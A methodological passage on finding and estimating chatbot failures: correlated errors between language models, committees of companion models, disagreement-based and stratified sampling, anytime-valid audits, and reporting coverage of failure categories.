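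The formula gives an average over random choices, and the failures of a particular pair of programs may overlap much less. Eckhardt and Lee give the extreme case of two programs that never fail on the same input. A tester can therefore benefit from choosing companions carefully.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile-interceptor experiment with AI programmers. They used five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry test. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Ron and colleagues traced many of these joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson believed that ambiguity had played no part in theirs. Redundancy still helped, since a single program failed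 387 times on average and a majority vote of three programs failed 131 times on average.

### Shared errors in language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random guesses.

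The share of failures that a tester would miss depends on these figures and on how often both models are wrong. Suppose the target fails on 1,000 questions and its companion is wrong on 600 of those. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the 600, a tester who checks only disagreements would miss 360 failures and find the other 640, or 64% of the target's failures. On yes/no questions, the models would give the same wrong answer on all 600, as the recall formula for two models implies.

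Kim and colleagues also looked for characteristics that predict matching errors. Having the same developer raised the agreement rate by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm, and having the same base architecture raised it by about 8 points on HuggingFace. Models of similar size also agreed more. On Helm, the rate was about 13 points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

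Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy, because two accurate models will agree often even if their errors are unrelated. They call it CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities. For a single question, it is the sum of p₁(o) × p₂(o) over the options o, and CAPA uses the average over all questions. Expected agreement assumes that the models err independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option, and every question has m options, it is

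a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1).

For example, suppose two models always assign all their probability to one of four options, and each is right 80% of the time. Their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, CAPA is 0.147/0.347, or 0.42. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum.

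Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. CAPA can help a tester compare possible companion models, but she can't get the recall from it. In the example, the two models could share anywhere from none to half of the target's failures and still have the same 80% agreement.

Wrong answer keys could explain part of the trend, but they probably aren't the main cause. If the key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate quantities and found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, and removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%.

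The pattern also appears in much newer models. Hossain and colleagues, whose panel of ten judges was equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model correctly picked the better of two responses 91 to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adjusting for how hard the weaker models found each question hardly changed the correlation, though strong models may find different questions hard.

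At an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, two such models would disagree on about 6.5% of the pairs of responses, and each would be wrong on half of those. When they agreed, both would still be wrong about 5% of the time, compared with 8% for either model overall.

Committees of more than two models sometimes agree on a wrong answer. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of models gave unanimous answers that were marked wrong on six of 198 science questions. Four of these answers were actually wrong, each because all the models followed the same convention or rule of thumb. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models all gave the same wrong answer to 172 (5.7%) of 3,000 yes/no questions about the world's writing systems.

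Tasks that require interpretation have a similar problem. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models label the difficulties that students showed in mathematics tutoring sessions. The models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the final labels from two human raters. They also agreed more than the two raters did before settling their differences. A majority vote of the models was no closer to the final labels than the best single model.

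### Differences that are not failures

On tasks with several acceptable answers, such as translation, the models in a committee may often disagree when none of them is wrong, and testing these harmless differences uses up the budget. In the first committee example, two models disagreed on 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts, and the target was wrong on 240 of those. Suppose a stricter rule for matching answers adds 2,000 prompts to the disagreement region, and on all of them both models gave good answers in different words. The region still contains 240 failures, but the yield falls from 24% to 8%, so 500 tests find about 40 failures instead of 120.

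Programs can differ harmlessly even when a problem has a single right answer. In an earlier experiment with the interceptor problem, some programs seemed to fail because they did the same arithmetic in a different order and rounded differently. Knight and Leveson avoided this by giving all their programmers the same function, which compared numbers to limited precision. Someone testing chatbots can likewise ignore differences in length and layout, or ask for the final answer in a fixed format.

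A fixed question format can itself create differences between models. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of multiple-choice questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, which could indicate missing knowledge. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern across 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and when Ali rotated the options, it followed the letter rather than the question. A tester can also rotate the options and count a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly with the right option in every position.

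Differences in policy are harder to remove. One developer may want its chatbot to discuss drug doses, while another wants its own to send the user to a pharmacist. Both chatbots can follow their instructions and still answer the same question differently, so the oracle has to judge the target by the target developer's rules. A tester could leave refusals out of the score, but would then miss cases where the target refuses a harmless request, such as the one for a synthetic biology study plan.

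For some tasks, a tester can compare what the answers do instead of how they look. Two sorting programs may share no code and still produce the same lists. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) ranks types of evidence by what they can detect. Comparing an output with a reference can detect a difference, but it can't show that the output matches another valid reference. The paper ranks this method below comparing the output with the real system whose behaviour it should reproduce.

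A companion model's answer is a weaker reference than a human's because nobody has checked it. Agreement with it is therefore weak evidence that the target model is right, and disagreement is only a reason to look more closely.

### Choosing companions with different errors

The evidence suggests that using a committee of models from different families reduces shared failures only slightly, if at all. Kim and colleagues found more matching errors between models from the same company, but the study of small models' estimates did not detect any extra correlation within families. Among the leading judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average error correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different providers and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models.

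Combining leading models with much weaker ones made a bigger difference. The average correlation between a leading judge and a small open-weight judge was only 0.07. But the small judges were wrong about 34% of the time, so their errors would also have caused many disagreements. The table shows what these figures imply for a target that is wrong on 800 of 10,000 pairs of responses.

| Companion | Disagreements | Target failures among them | Yield | Recall | Failures found in 500 tests |
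|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model (wrong on 8%, correlation 0.56) | 648 | 324 | 50% | 40% | 250 |
| Small open-weight model (wrong on 34%, correlation 0.07) | 3,476 | 438 | 13% | 55% | 63 |

With 500 verdicts, the tester should use the leading companion, despite the strong correlation. She could find more failures in total with the small companion, but only if she had thousands of verdicts. The small companion also misses 45% of the failures, because when there are only two choices, a model that is often wrong will often be wrong in the same cases as the target. It would presumably miss fewer on questions with more options.

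A larger committee can reveal failures that a pair of models would miss. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and the best was right on 90.5% of the questions. All 15 were wrong on only 1.6%, so at least one other model was right on five sixths of the questions the best model got wrong. It is hard to tell which one, because the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on only 84.3% of the questions. The tester can use such a committee to find suspicious prompts, but it shouldn't replace the oracle. She also needs a way to rank the disagreements, because a committee that large may disagree on most of the pool.

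Hossain and colleagues distinguish errors that most judges make together from errors concentrated in a smaller group. Both kinds can make a majority vote wrong, but a tester who looks for any disagreement misses only the first kind, because with the second, the judges outside the smaller group still dissent.

Another remedy is to use a stronger companion, which is right on many of the questions that the target gets wrong. The companion has to be clearly stronger. When Mistral 7B was the target and the companion was only one percentage point more accurate, one of the scores described earlier ranked errors worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.42. Developers of the strongest models may have no stronger companion to use, and the similarity between leading models limits what they can learn from a rival's model.

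A committee may also lose diversity over time. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in N-version systems, where debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs more alike. Something similar could happen if a developer trained both the target and its companion on corrections from the same tests. The two would disagree less often but might still share errors that the tests missed.

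### Checking prompts on which the models agree

Some checks don't require a second model. Knight's report describes data diversity, or running one program on several versions of the same input. In the interceptor problem, moving each radar point by a tiny distance often turned a failing input into one the program handled correctly. Larger shifts worked better, and some faults were much easier to avoid than others. A tester can do the same with a chatbot by rephrasing a prompt and checking whether the answer changes. This can expose errors that depend on the wording, but a chatbot that has learned a common myth will probably repeat it however the prompt is worded.

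Another option is to ask for the answer in two different forms. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested this with language models that translated informal descriptions of programs into formal logic. Pairs of translations into two different formal languages had a lower rate of matching errors than pairs in one language. The rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7% on one benchmark, but only from 25.2% to 21.9% on another.

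The tester can also challenge the answers. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight answers to each of a set of medical questions. All eight matched on 55 to 59% of the questions in three benchmarks, and 13 to 22% of those unanimous answers were wrong. The researchers then asked the questions again and supplied retrieved text that argued against the answer. Between 14.0 and 26.5% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 3.3 to 5.5% of the right ones. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 answers tested, so the retrieved text seems to have caused the changes.

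Suppose 150 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong, and counter-evidence changes 20% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones. The tester would have 64 changed answers to check, of which 30 (47%) would originally have been wrong. That is about three times the rate she would find by checking unanimous answers at random, but the other 120 wrong answers would remain unchanged.

When an answer can be run, running it is a better check, because a running system doesn't repeat a language model's errors. Grynets and colleagues tested an agent that converts database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. The agent had accepted 114 of its own conversions, but comparison with a real Oracle database showed that 25 of these were wrong or could not be verified. Such a comparison can still miss errors on untested inputs, and most chatbot answers can't be run at all.

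Unlike the checks above, a random audit does not depend on a guess about how shared failures arise. The tester draws prompts at random from those on which the models agree and sends them to the oracle, so every shared failure has the same chance of selection. The drawback is that an audit finds few failures. In the first example, the target failed on 160 of the 9,000 prompts on which the two models agreed, so an audit of 100 prompts would find about two failures. The next section covers how large the audit should be.

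The audit needs an oracle that doesn't share the committee's errors. Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the key inflated the scores of models less accurate than that one, because wrong answers that matched the key were marked correct. Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The tester should therefore use a person or a reliable answer key to check answers to prompts on which models agree.

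Besides counting a shared failure, the tester can use it to look for others. If the audit shows that both models misread dates written with the day first, she can test other prompts with such dates, including those on which the models agree. She can also try the failing prompt on other models and, if one answers correctly, add it to the committee.

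## How should a test budget be split between disagreement and even coverage?

A tester who wants both to find failures and to know how often they happen has to divide her budget, because the best method for one aim is bad for the other. The earlier pool has 200 failures among 10,000 prompts, and 120 of those failures are in a high-disagreement region of 1,000 prompts. A random sample of 500 tests would find about 60 failures if drawn from the region and about 10 if drawn from the whole pool. But 12% of the tests in the region would fail, while the chatbot's true failure rate is 2%. More tests in the region would not close this gap, because it comes from where she looked and not from chance.

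A random sample of the whole pool gives a failure rate that is right on average. The standard error of a rate p estimated from n random tests is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.02 × 0.98/500), or 0.63 percentage points. Her estimate would usually fall between 1.4% and 2.6%. (This and the later standard errors leave out the correction for a pool of limited size, which would lower most of them by about 3%.)

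### Weighting the results

She can pursue both aims by testing some prompts inside the region and some outside, then weighting the results. Suppose she draws 139 prompts at random from the 1,000 in the region and 361 from the 9,000 outside it, and finds 17 failures in the first group and 3 in the second. Each test in the region represents about 7.2 prompts (1,000/139), and each test outside represents about 24.9 (9,000/361). The 17 failures therefore represent about 122 prompts and the 3 failures about 75, for a total of 197 in 10,000, or 2.0%. The unweighted rate, 20 failures in 500 tests or 4%, is misleading because she tested a larger share of the prompts in the region, where failures were more common.

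The weighted estimate is right on average even with a poor committee, though it is less precise. This requires drawing prompts at random within each part. If she instead tested the 139 prompts with the highest scores, they would probably fail more often than the rest of the region, and counting each as 7.2 prompts would overestimate the failure rate.

The numbers 139 and 361 come from a rule named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. Write W for a part's share of the pool, n for the number of tests in it, and σ for the standard deviation of its results, which is √(p(1 − p)) when each result is either a failure or a success. The squared standard error of the weighted estimate is the sum over the parts of

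W²σ² / n.

One more test in a part lowers its term by about W²σ²/n². The split is best when one more test would help equally in either part, which happens when n is proportional to W × σ. Neyman allocation therefore gives each part tests in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. The region has a standard deviation of √(0.12 × 0.88) = 0.325, which gives 325 when multiplied by its 1,000 prompts. The rest has a failure rate of 0.89% and a standard deviation of 0.094, which gives 845 when multiplied by its 9,000 prompts. The region's share is 325/1,170, or 28%, so it gets 139 of the 500 tests.

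The table shows what other splits would give.

| Tests in the region | Tests outside | Failures found | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 450 | 10 | 0.61 |
| 139 | 361 | 20 | 0.52 |
| 250 | 250 | 32 | 0.57 |
| 300 | 200 | 38 | 0.63 |
| 400 | 100 | 49 | 0.86 |
| 500 | 0 | 60 | no valid estimate |

Neyman allocation finds twice as many failures as a random sample, which would need about 716 tests to match its precision. With 300 tests in the region, the tester has the same precision as a random sample and finds nearly four times as many failures. So over much of this range, finding more failures hardly conflicts with precision. The conflict becomes serious in the last 200 tests, where each increase in failures found greatly reduces precision.

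The rule helps estimate failure rates, but it can send too few tests to the regions where failures are most common. If every prompt in the region failed, the standard deviation there would be zero and a few tests would be enough to estimate the failure rate, but a tester collecting failures would want to use the whole budget there.

She also doesn't know the failure rates in advance, but she can guess them or estimate them from a small first batch. A rough estimate is enough, because any number from 100 to 200 tests in the region gives a standard error below 0.54 points. A worse case is a committee whose disagreements don't predict failures, so that 2% of the prompts fail both inside and outside the region. A split of 300 and 200 would then find 10 failures, the same as a random sample, but its standard error would be 0.89 points instead of 0.63.

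### Active testing of language models

Active testing methods estimate a model's performance from few labels by choosing which inputs to label. Many of them give each input its own probability of selection instead of dividing the pool into parts.

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* describes one in which that probability depends on disagreement. A second model, the surrogate, predicts the answer to each input. The chance of selecting an input is proportional to the cross-entropy between the two models' predictions,

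−Σ s(y) ln t(y),

where s(y) and t(y) are the probabilities that the surrogate and the target give to answer y. If both give 0.9 to "positive" and 0.1 to "negative", the cross-entropy is 0.33. If the target reverses the two numbers, it is 2.08, so the method is about six times as likely to pick that input. The score is also fairly high when both models are unsure, so it combines disagreement with uncertainty, much like the total score that worked best for free text.

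The method then weights each result to undo the uneven selection. With N inputs in the pool and M tests in all, the result of the m-th test gets the weight

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1),

where q is the probability with which the method picked that input from those remaining. If all the remaining inputs were equally likely, the weight is 1. For the first of 500 tests in a pool of 10,000, an input five times as likely as average gets a weight of 0.24, and one with a tenth of the average probability gets 9.6. The average of the weighted losses is known as the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE.

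The researchers tried this on four text classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, with two sizes of the now old Llama 2 as targets. They estimated the target's average logarithmic loss, which penalises confident errors most, rather than its failure rate. The squared error of the estimate was a median of 32% lower than with random sampling across tasks, models and budgets of up to 400 labels. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters was good enough to test a target with 70 billion. On the harder multiple-choice questions of MMLU, a small Gemma model was an especially efficient surrogate for the Llama targets, which fits the advice to look for companions outside the target's family.

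In one test, the researchers chose inputs by the surrogate's entropy, without running the target on the pool. The method still worked well, so disagreement was not essential to the result.

The method did badly when a 70-billion-parameter surrogate tested a model of the same size on film reviews. The cause was the wrong labels mentioned earlier, and the problem disappeared once the researchers removed the suspicious extracts. The wrong labels probably had such a large effect because of the weights. If both models are sure that a review is positive but it is labelled "negative", the method seldom picks it. When it does, it multiplies a very large loss by a very large weight. A shared failure would have the same effect, since both models would again agree on an answer that contradicts the label.

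### Why the weights can fail

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* tried to apply LURE to models that generate answers of many tokens. The first attempt chose inputs by the surrogate's average per-token uncertainty and did no better than uniform random sampling on any of four benchmarks. One suspected reason was that this uncertainty reflects wording as well as meaning. The second attempt used semantic entropy, which groups answers with the same meaning, but it also failed. The researchers concluded that the weights were at fault, not just the uncertainty score.

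For example, suppose the tester picks from the 10,000 prompts with probability proportional to a score that is a hundred times as high in the region as outside it. About 450 of her 500 tests fall in the region and about 50 outside, so each outside test represents 180 prompts. Those 50 tests will probably include no failures, in which case her estimate will be about 1.2%. If they include one, it rises to about 3%. The estimate is right on average over many repetitions, but she runs the test only once, and its standard error is 1.2 percentage points, about twice that of a random sample.

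The danger is greatest where the surrogate's uncertainty is low but the target is wrong. Semantic entropy is exactly zero for many inputs, so a tester would never select them without setting a minimum probability. One way to set it is to draw half of the tests uniformly from the whole pool. Every prompt then has at least half the average chance of selection, so no weight can exceed 2.

The study's own remedy was to divide the pool into parts and sample at random within each. A smaller surrogate answers every question ten times. Questions on which its answers all agree form one part, and the others form four parts of equal size by semantic entropy. The number of tests in each part is proportional to

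size × (√(c(1 − c)) + 0.75),

where c is the average share of the ten answers that match the most common one. The square root stands in for the unknown standard deviation of the target's results. Since it can't exceed 0.5, no part can be sampled more than 1.7 times as heavily as another. This is a cautious version of Neyman allocation, well short of the ratio of 3.5 in the example above. When the researchers replaced 0.75 with smaller or larger constants, values from 0.5 to 1 did about equally well, and values of 2 and 5 did worse.

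This is the method mentioned earlier that cut the squared error by up to 28%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it needed 22 labels to estimate GPT-5.4's performance as precisely as 30 random ones. Across the four benchmarks, it needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling. The next table separates the effect of dividing the pool from that of the allocation. It shows the average squared error on one benchmark, relative to uniform sampling, for budgets from 50 to 800 labels.

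| Tests per part | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 91.4% |
| The same number in each | 90.9% |
| Approximate Neyman allocation | 83.7% |
| Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations | 82.8% |

Sampling the uncertain parts more heavily nearly doubled the gain from dividing the pool. Small differences between the rows mean little, since at 100 labels the approximate rule beat the true one, which should be the best possible, by 80.7% to 85.7%.

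These results are encouraging for a split by disagreement, but the experiments did not include one. The parts came from a single surrogate's uncertainty, and the versions of LURE that failed also used the surrogate's uncertainty, not its disagreement with the target. The proof that the weighted estimate is right on average also applies to a split by disagreement, because it holds for any division of the pool, as long as every part gets at least one test. How much precision a committee would add is unknown. All four benchmarks had answers that a program could check, so it is also unknown how the method would behave when a chatbot's judges give uncertain verdicts.

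### Stopping early

With an ordinary significance test, it is a mistake to keep checking the verdicts as they arrive and stop as soon as they look conclusive. Each check is another chance of a false alarm, and a tester who keeps testing and checking for long enough is certain to get one.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure that stays valid no matter when the tester stops or how she picks her tests along the way. It works like a series of bets against a claim about the system. Suppose the claim is that at least 95% of the chatbot's answers are acceptable in every group of prompts that makes up 5% or more of the pool. The tester starts with a stake of 1. Before each verdict, she chooses a group, draws a prompt from it at random and bets that the group's failure rate is 12% instead of 5%. A failure multiplies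 her stake by 0.12/0.05 = 2.4, and an acceptable answer multiplies it by 0.88/0.95 = 0.93.

If 5% of the answers in the group fail, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2.4 + 0.95 × 0.926 = 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average. If fewer fail, it tends to shrink. In either case, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often she checks, so if it does reach 20, she can reject the claim with a 5% risk of error. In the high-disagreement region, where 12% of the answers fail, the stake would typically grow by about 4% per test and pass 20 after 80 or 90 tests. Eight failures in the first 60 tests would also be enough.

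The claim covers only groups above a certain size. The region is large enough, with 10% of the pool, but the 80 highest-scoring prompts are not, so a bad result on them alone wouldn't refute the claim.

Of the betting methods Zhou and colleagues tried, the most effective adjusts each bet to the failure rate estimated from earlier verdicts. It also divides the stake among several possible starting points, because an auditor may need some tests to find the weak group. In a simulated system with a hidden weakness in chemistry questions, an auditor who knew about the weakness needed only 15 to 25 tests to establish it. Adaptive auditors, which had to discover the weakness, did much better than auditors with a fixed sampling plan.

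In a second experiment, they audited a language model that extracts facts about patients' circumstances, such as housing or substance use, from clinical notes. Its answers matched those of human readers in 88% of cases overall, but in only 58% for the weakest of 28 categories. The adaptive auditor was not given the categories, but it learned from the verdicts which notes the model was likely to get wrong. It sampled the weak categories most, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it. A committee's disagreement scores could guide the first few choices in such an audit, when there are no verdicts to learn from, though the experiments did not include this.

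The procedure can stop early only to fail a system. The auditor sets a budget in advance, say 200 tests, and Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid method can declare a pass before then with a probability greater than the permitted error rate. Even if the first 150 tests go well, the last 50 might reveal a weakness. A pass at the end means only that this way of searching found no weakness. In the simulations, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had the weakness.

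The procedure doesn't estimate the failure rate either. If the tester stops as soon as her stake passes 20, she has probably just seen more failures than usual, so the share of failures in her tests will tend to be higher than the true rate. She should complete the random samples before she estimates a rate.

### Finding different kinds of failure

The tester may also want her failures to come from as many separate problems as possible. To that end, *DeepGD* chooses test images as a set, based on both the target's uncertainty and the set's geometric diversity. It measures uncertainty by the set's average DeepGini score. To measure diversity, it uses a separate network to turn each image into a list of numbers, then calculates the squared volume of the shape that these lists span. For two images with two numbers each, the shape is a parallelogram and diversity is its squared area. The lists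 (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a diversity of 1, while the nearly identical lists (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) give 0.01.

The search starts with 700 random sets of images. It repeatedly combines the better sets and replaces images that add little uncertainty or diversity. After 300 rounds, it picks the set that comes closest to the best available value on both measures.

Each cluster of misclassified images counts as one fault, as in *CAFD*. The table shows the number of faults each test set found as a percentage of the maximum possible for a set of that size, averaged over six classifier-dataset pairs.

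| Selection | 100 tests | 300 tests | 500 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12% | 21% | 31% |
| Uncertainty (DeepGini) | 42% | 54% | 68% |
| Uncertainty (highest class probability) | 44% | 56% | 70% |
| Uncertainty and diversity | 47% | 58% | 72% |

Most of the improvement over random selection comes from uncertainty. Adding diversity found more faults than DeepGini in nearly every case, but only by four or five points on average, and by two or three points over the other uncertainty score. Even these gains may be overstated, because the clusters that define the faults come from the same image network as the diversity measure, which gives sets chosen for diversity an advantage in the count. The classifiers were also only 83% to 88% accurate, because the researchers had left some of them slightly undertrained. In a more reliable system, varied tests might contain fewer failures.

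Diversity may matter more when the tester selects inputs by disagreement, because on one image classifier, disagreement among training checkpoints found far fewer kinds of failure than DeepGini did. The weighted k-center rule is a simple way to add diversity, but none of these studies measured how many more faults it finds.

### When early results narrow the search

Following up on failures can make the tests less varied. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language model writes test prompts, a second answers them and a third judges the answers. The system uses the judge's verdicts to choose which of 12 risk categories to test next. For a category with n tests so far and f failures, it draws a random number from a beta distribution with parameters f + 1 and n − f + 1, then tests the category with the largest draw. Draws are around 0.5 for a category with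 five failures in ten tests and around 0.08 for one with no failures in ten. An untested category can produce any number from 0 to 1, so it still has a good chance of being chosen.

This rule, called Thompson sampling, balances new areas against productive ones, but luck strongly affects its early choices. Suppose two categories have the same failure rate, and each has had one test. If the system fails the first category's test and passes the second's, the first category has a five in six chance of getting the next test. Later results would gradually correct the imbalance, but a small budget may run out first.

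In one run of 99 tests, the system tried each of the 12 categories once without finding a failure, then found its first on the 13th test. Of the 87 tests after the initial scan, 58 went to two categories, which together would have received about 15 under an even split. That may have been a sensible use of the budget if those categories were the weakest. Zhang and colleagues caution that an early success can lead the search towards similar strategies, but they did not measure how much variety the search loses. To counteract this, they give the test-writing model short descriptions of recent and high-scoring tests and require it to change features such as the topic, language or format.

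The failure rate in such a search can depend on the judge as well as the target. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the target and the test writer the same and changed only the judge. Each run's failure rate settled by about 225 tests, at between 28% and 77% depending on the judge. When they sent the target a fixed set of prompts instead, the same judges found failure rates of 0 to 5.5%. A stable rate shows only that the search has settled into a pattern. None of these percentages measures how often users would see the target fail.

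### Reporting coverage of categories

A search can raise its success rate by repeating one kind of test. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) therefore propose also reporting the share of categories in which at least one test exposed a failure. They work on security tests of AI agents, but the measure suits any list of topics or task types.

Results from a system called ASPIRE show that a search with a higher success rate can find fewer distinct vulnerabilities. A search that only followed up on earlier successes succeeded in 45.5% of cases and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. A search that only explored succeeded in 40.0% of cases but found 81, more than three times as many.

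Damianakis and Psounis prefer a fixed list of categories to a measure of distance between texts, because a tester or an automated search can increase the distance with superficial changes in wording. A fair comparison requires that the categories not overlap and that everyone sort failures into them in the same way. Even then, the count leaves out any kind of failure that is not on the list.

The number of tests per category also affects the reported coverage. Suppose the chatbot fails on 2% of prompts in each of 20 topics and the tester tries 25 prompts per topic. Each topic has a 40% chance of showing a failure, so she would report coverage of about 8 topics in 20, although all 20 have the same failure rate. With 100 tests per topic, she would report about 17. She should give the number of tests and failures for every topic, and compare coverage only between methods with equal budgets.

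### A mixed budget

These results suggest dividing the 500 verdicts in three.

| Tests | How she picks them | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | At random from outside the region | Shared failures, failure rate |
| 200 | At random from the region | Failures, failure rate |
| 100 | Freely, using the earlier verdicts | New kinds of failure |

The two random samples alone estimate the failure rate with a standard error of 0.64 percentage points, almost the same as that from 500 tests drawn at random from the whole pool. They should find about 26 failures. If the free tests did no better than random ones from the region, they would add 12 more, making 38. The tester may well do better than that by using the verdicts to choose the free tests, or she may accept fewer failures to find more kinds of failure. The rate estimate has to exclude the free tests because choosing them this way leaves their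 selection probabilities unknown.

She should fix the region's boundary and draw both random samples before she sees any verdicts. She can apply the betting procedure to the region's results as they come in, and may learn early that the chatbot isn't ready for release. For the free tests, she can start with the most common patterns of failure, then use the weighted k-center rule to reach prompts unlike those already tested. She should also use some of the 100 on any topic with few tests.

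The size of the outside sample depends on what she needs to rule out, since it is her only protection against failures that the whole committee shares. If she runs *a* tests there and finds no failures, she can be about 95% confident that the failure rate outside the region is below 3/*a*. For 100 tests the limit is 3%, or 270 failures among the 9,000 prompts. For 200 it is 1.5%, or 135 failures, and for 300 it is 1%, or 90. The example has 80 failures outside the region, and a sample of 200 has a 17% chance of missing them all. She would then estimate an overall failure rate of about 1.2% instead of 2%, and the usual formula would give a standard error that is far too small. If shared failures could do serious harm, she should move the free tests to the outside sample first.

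Researchers have tried most of these elements, but separately and under different conditions. Dividing the inputs into parts and sampling randomly within each has worked on language models, with parts based on one model's uncertainty. Sampling by disagreement has worked for estimating the loss of text classifiers. The evidence for combining a suspicion score with diversity comes from image classifiers, where the score was the target's own uncertainty. Researchers have tested the betting procedure on simulated weaknesses and on one real system. CART beat replaying fixed prompts, which is a weaker baseline than random sampling from a large pool.

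None of these studies tested the whole design. A direct trial would take one current chatbot and a pool of real prompts, then collect 500 human verdicts for the mixed design and 500 for a plain random sample. It would compare the number of failures found, the kinds of failure and the error in the estimated failure rate. It should include a third arm that uses the chatbot's own uncertainty to choose the region, since that takes less computation than running a committee and has done nearly as well on classifiers.
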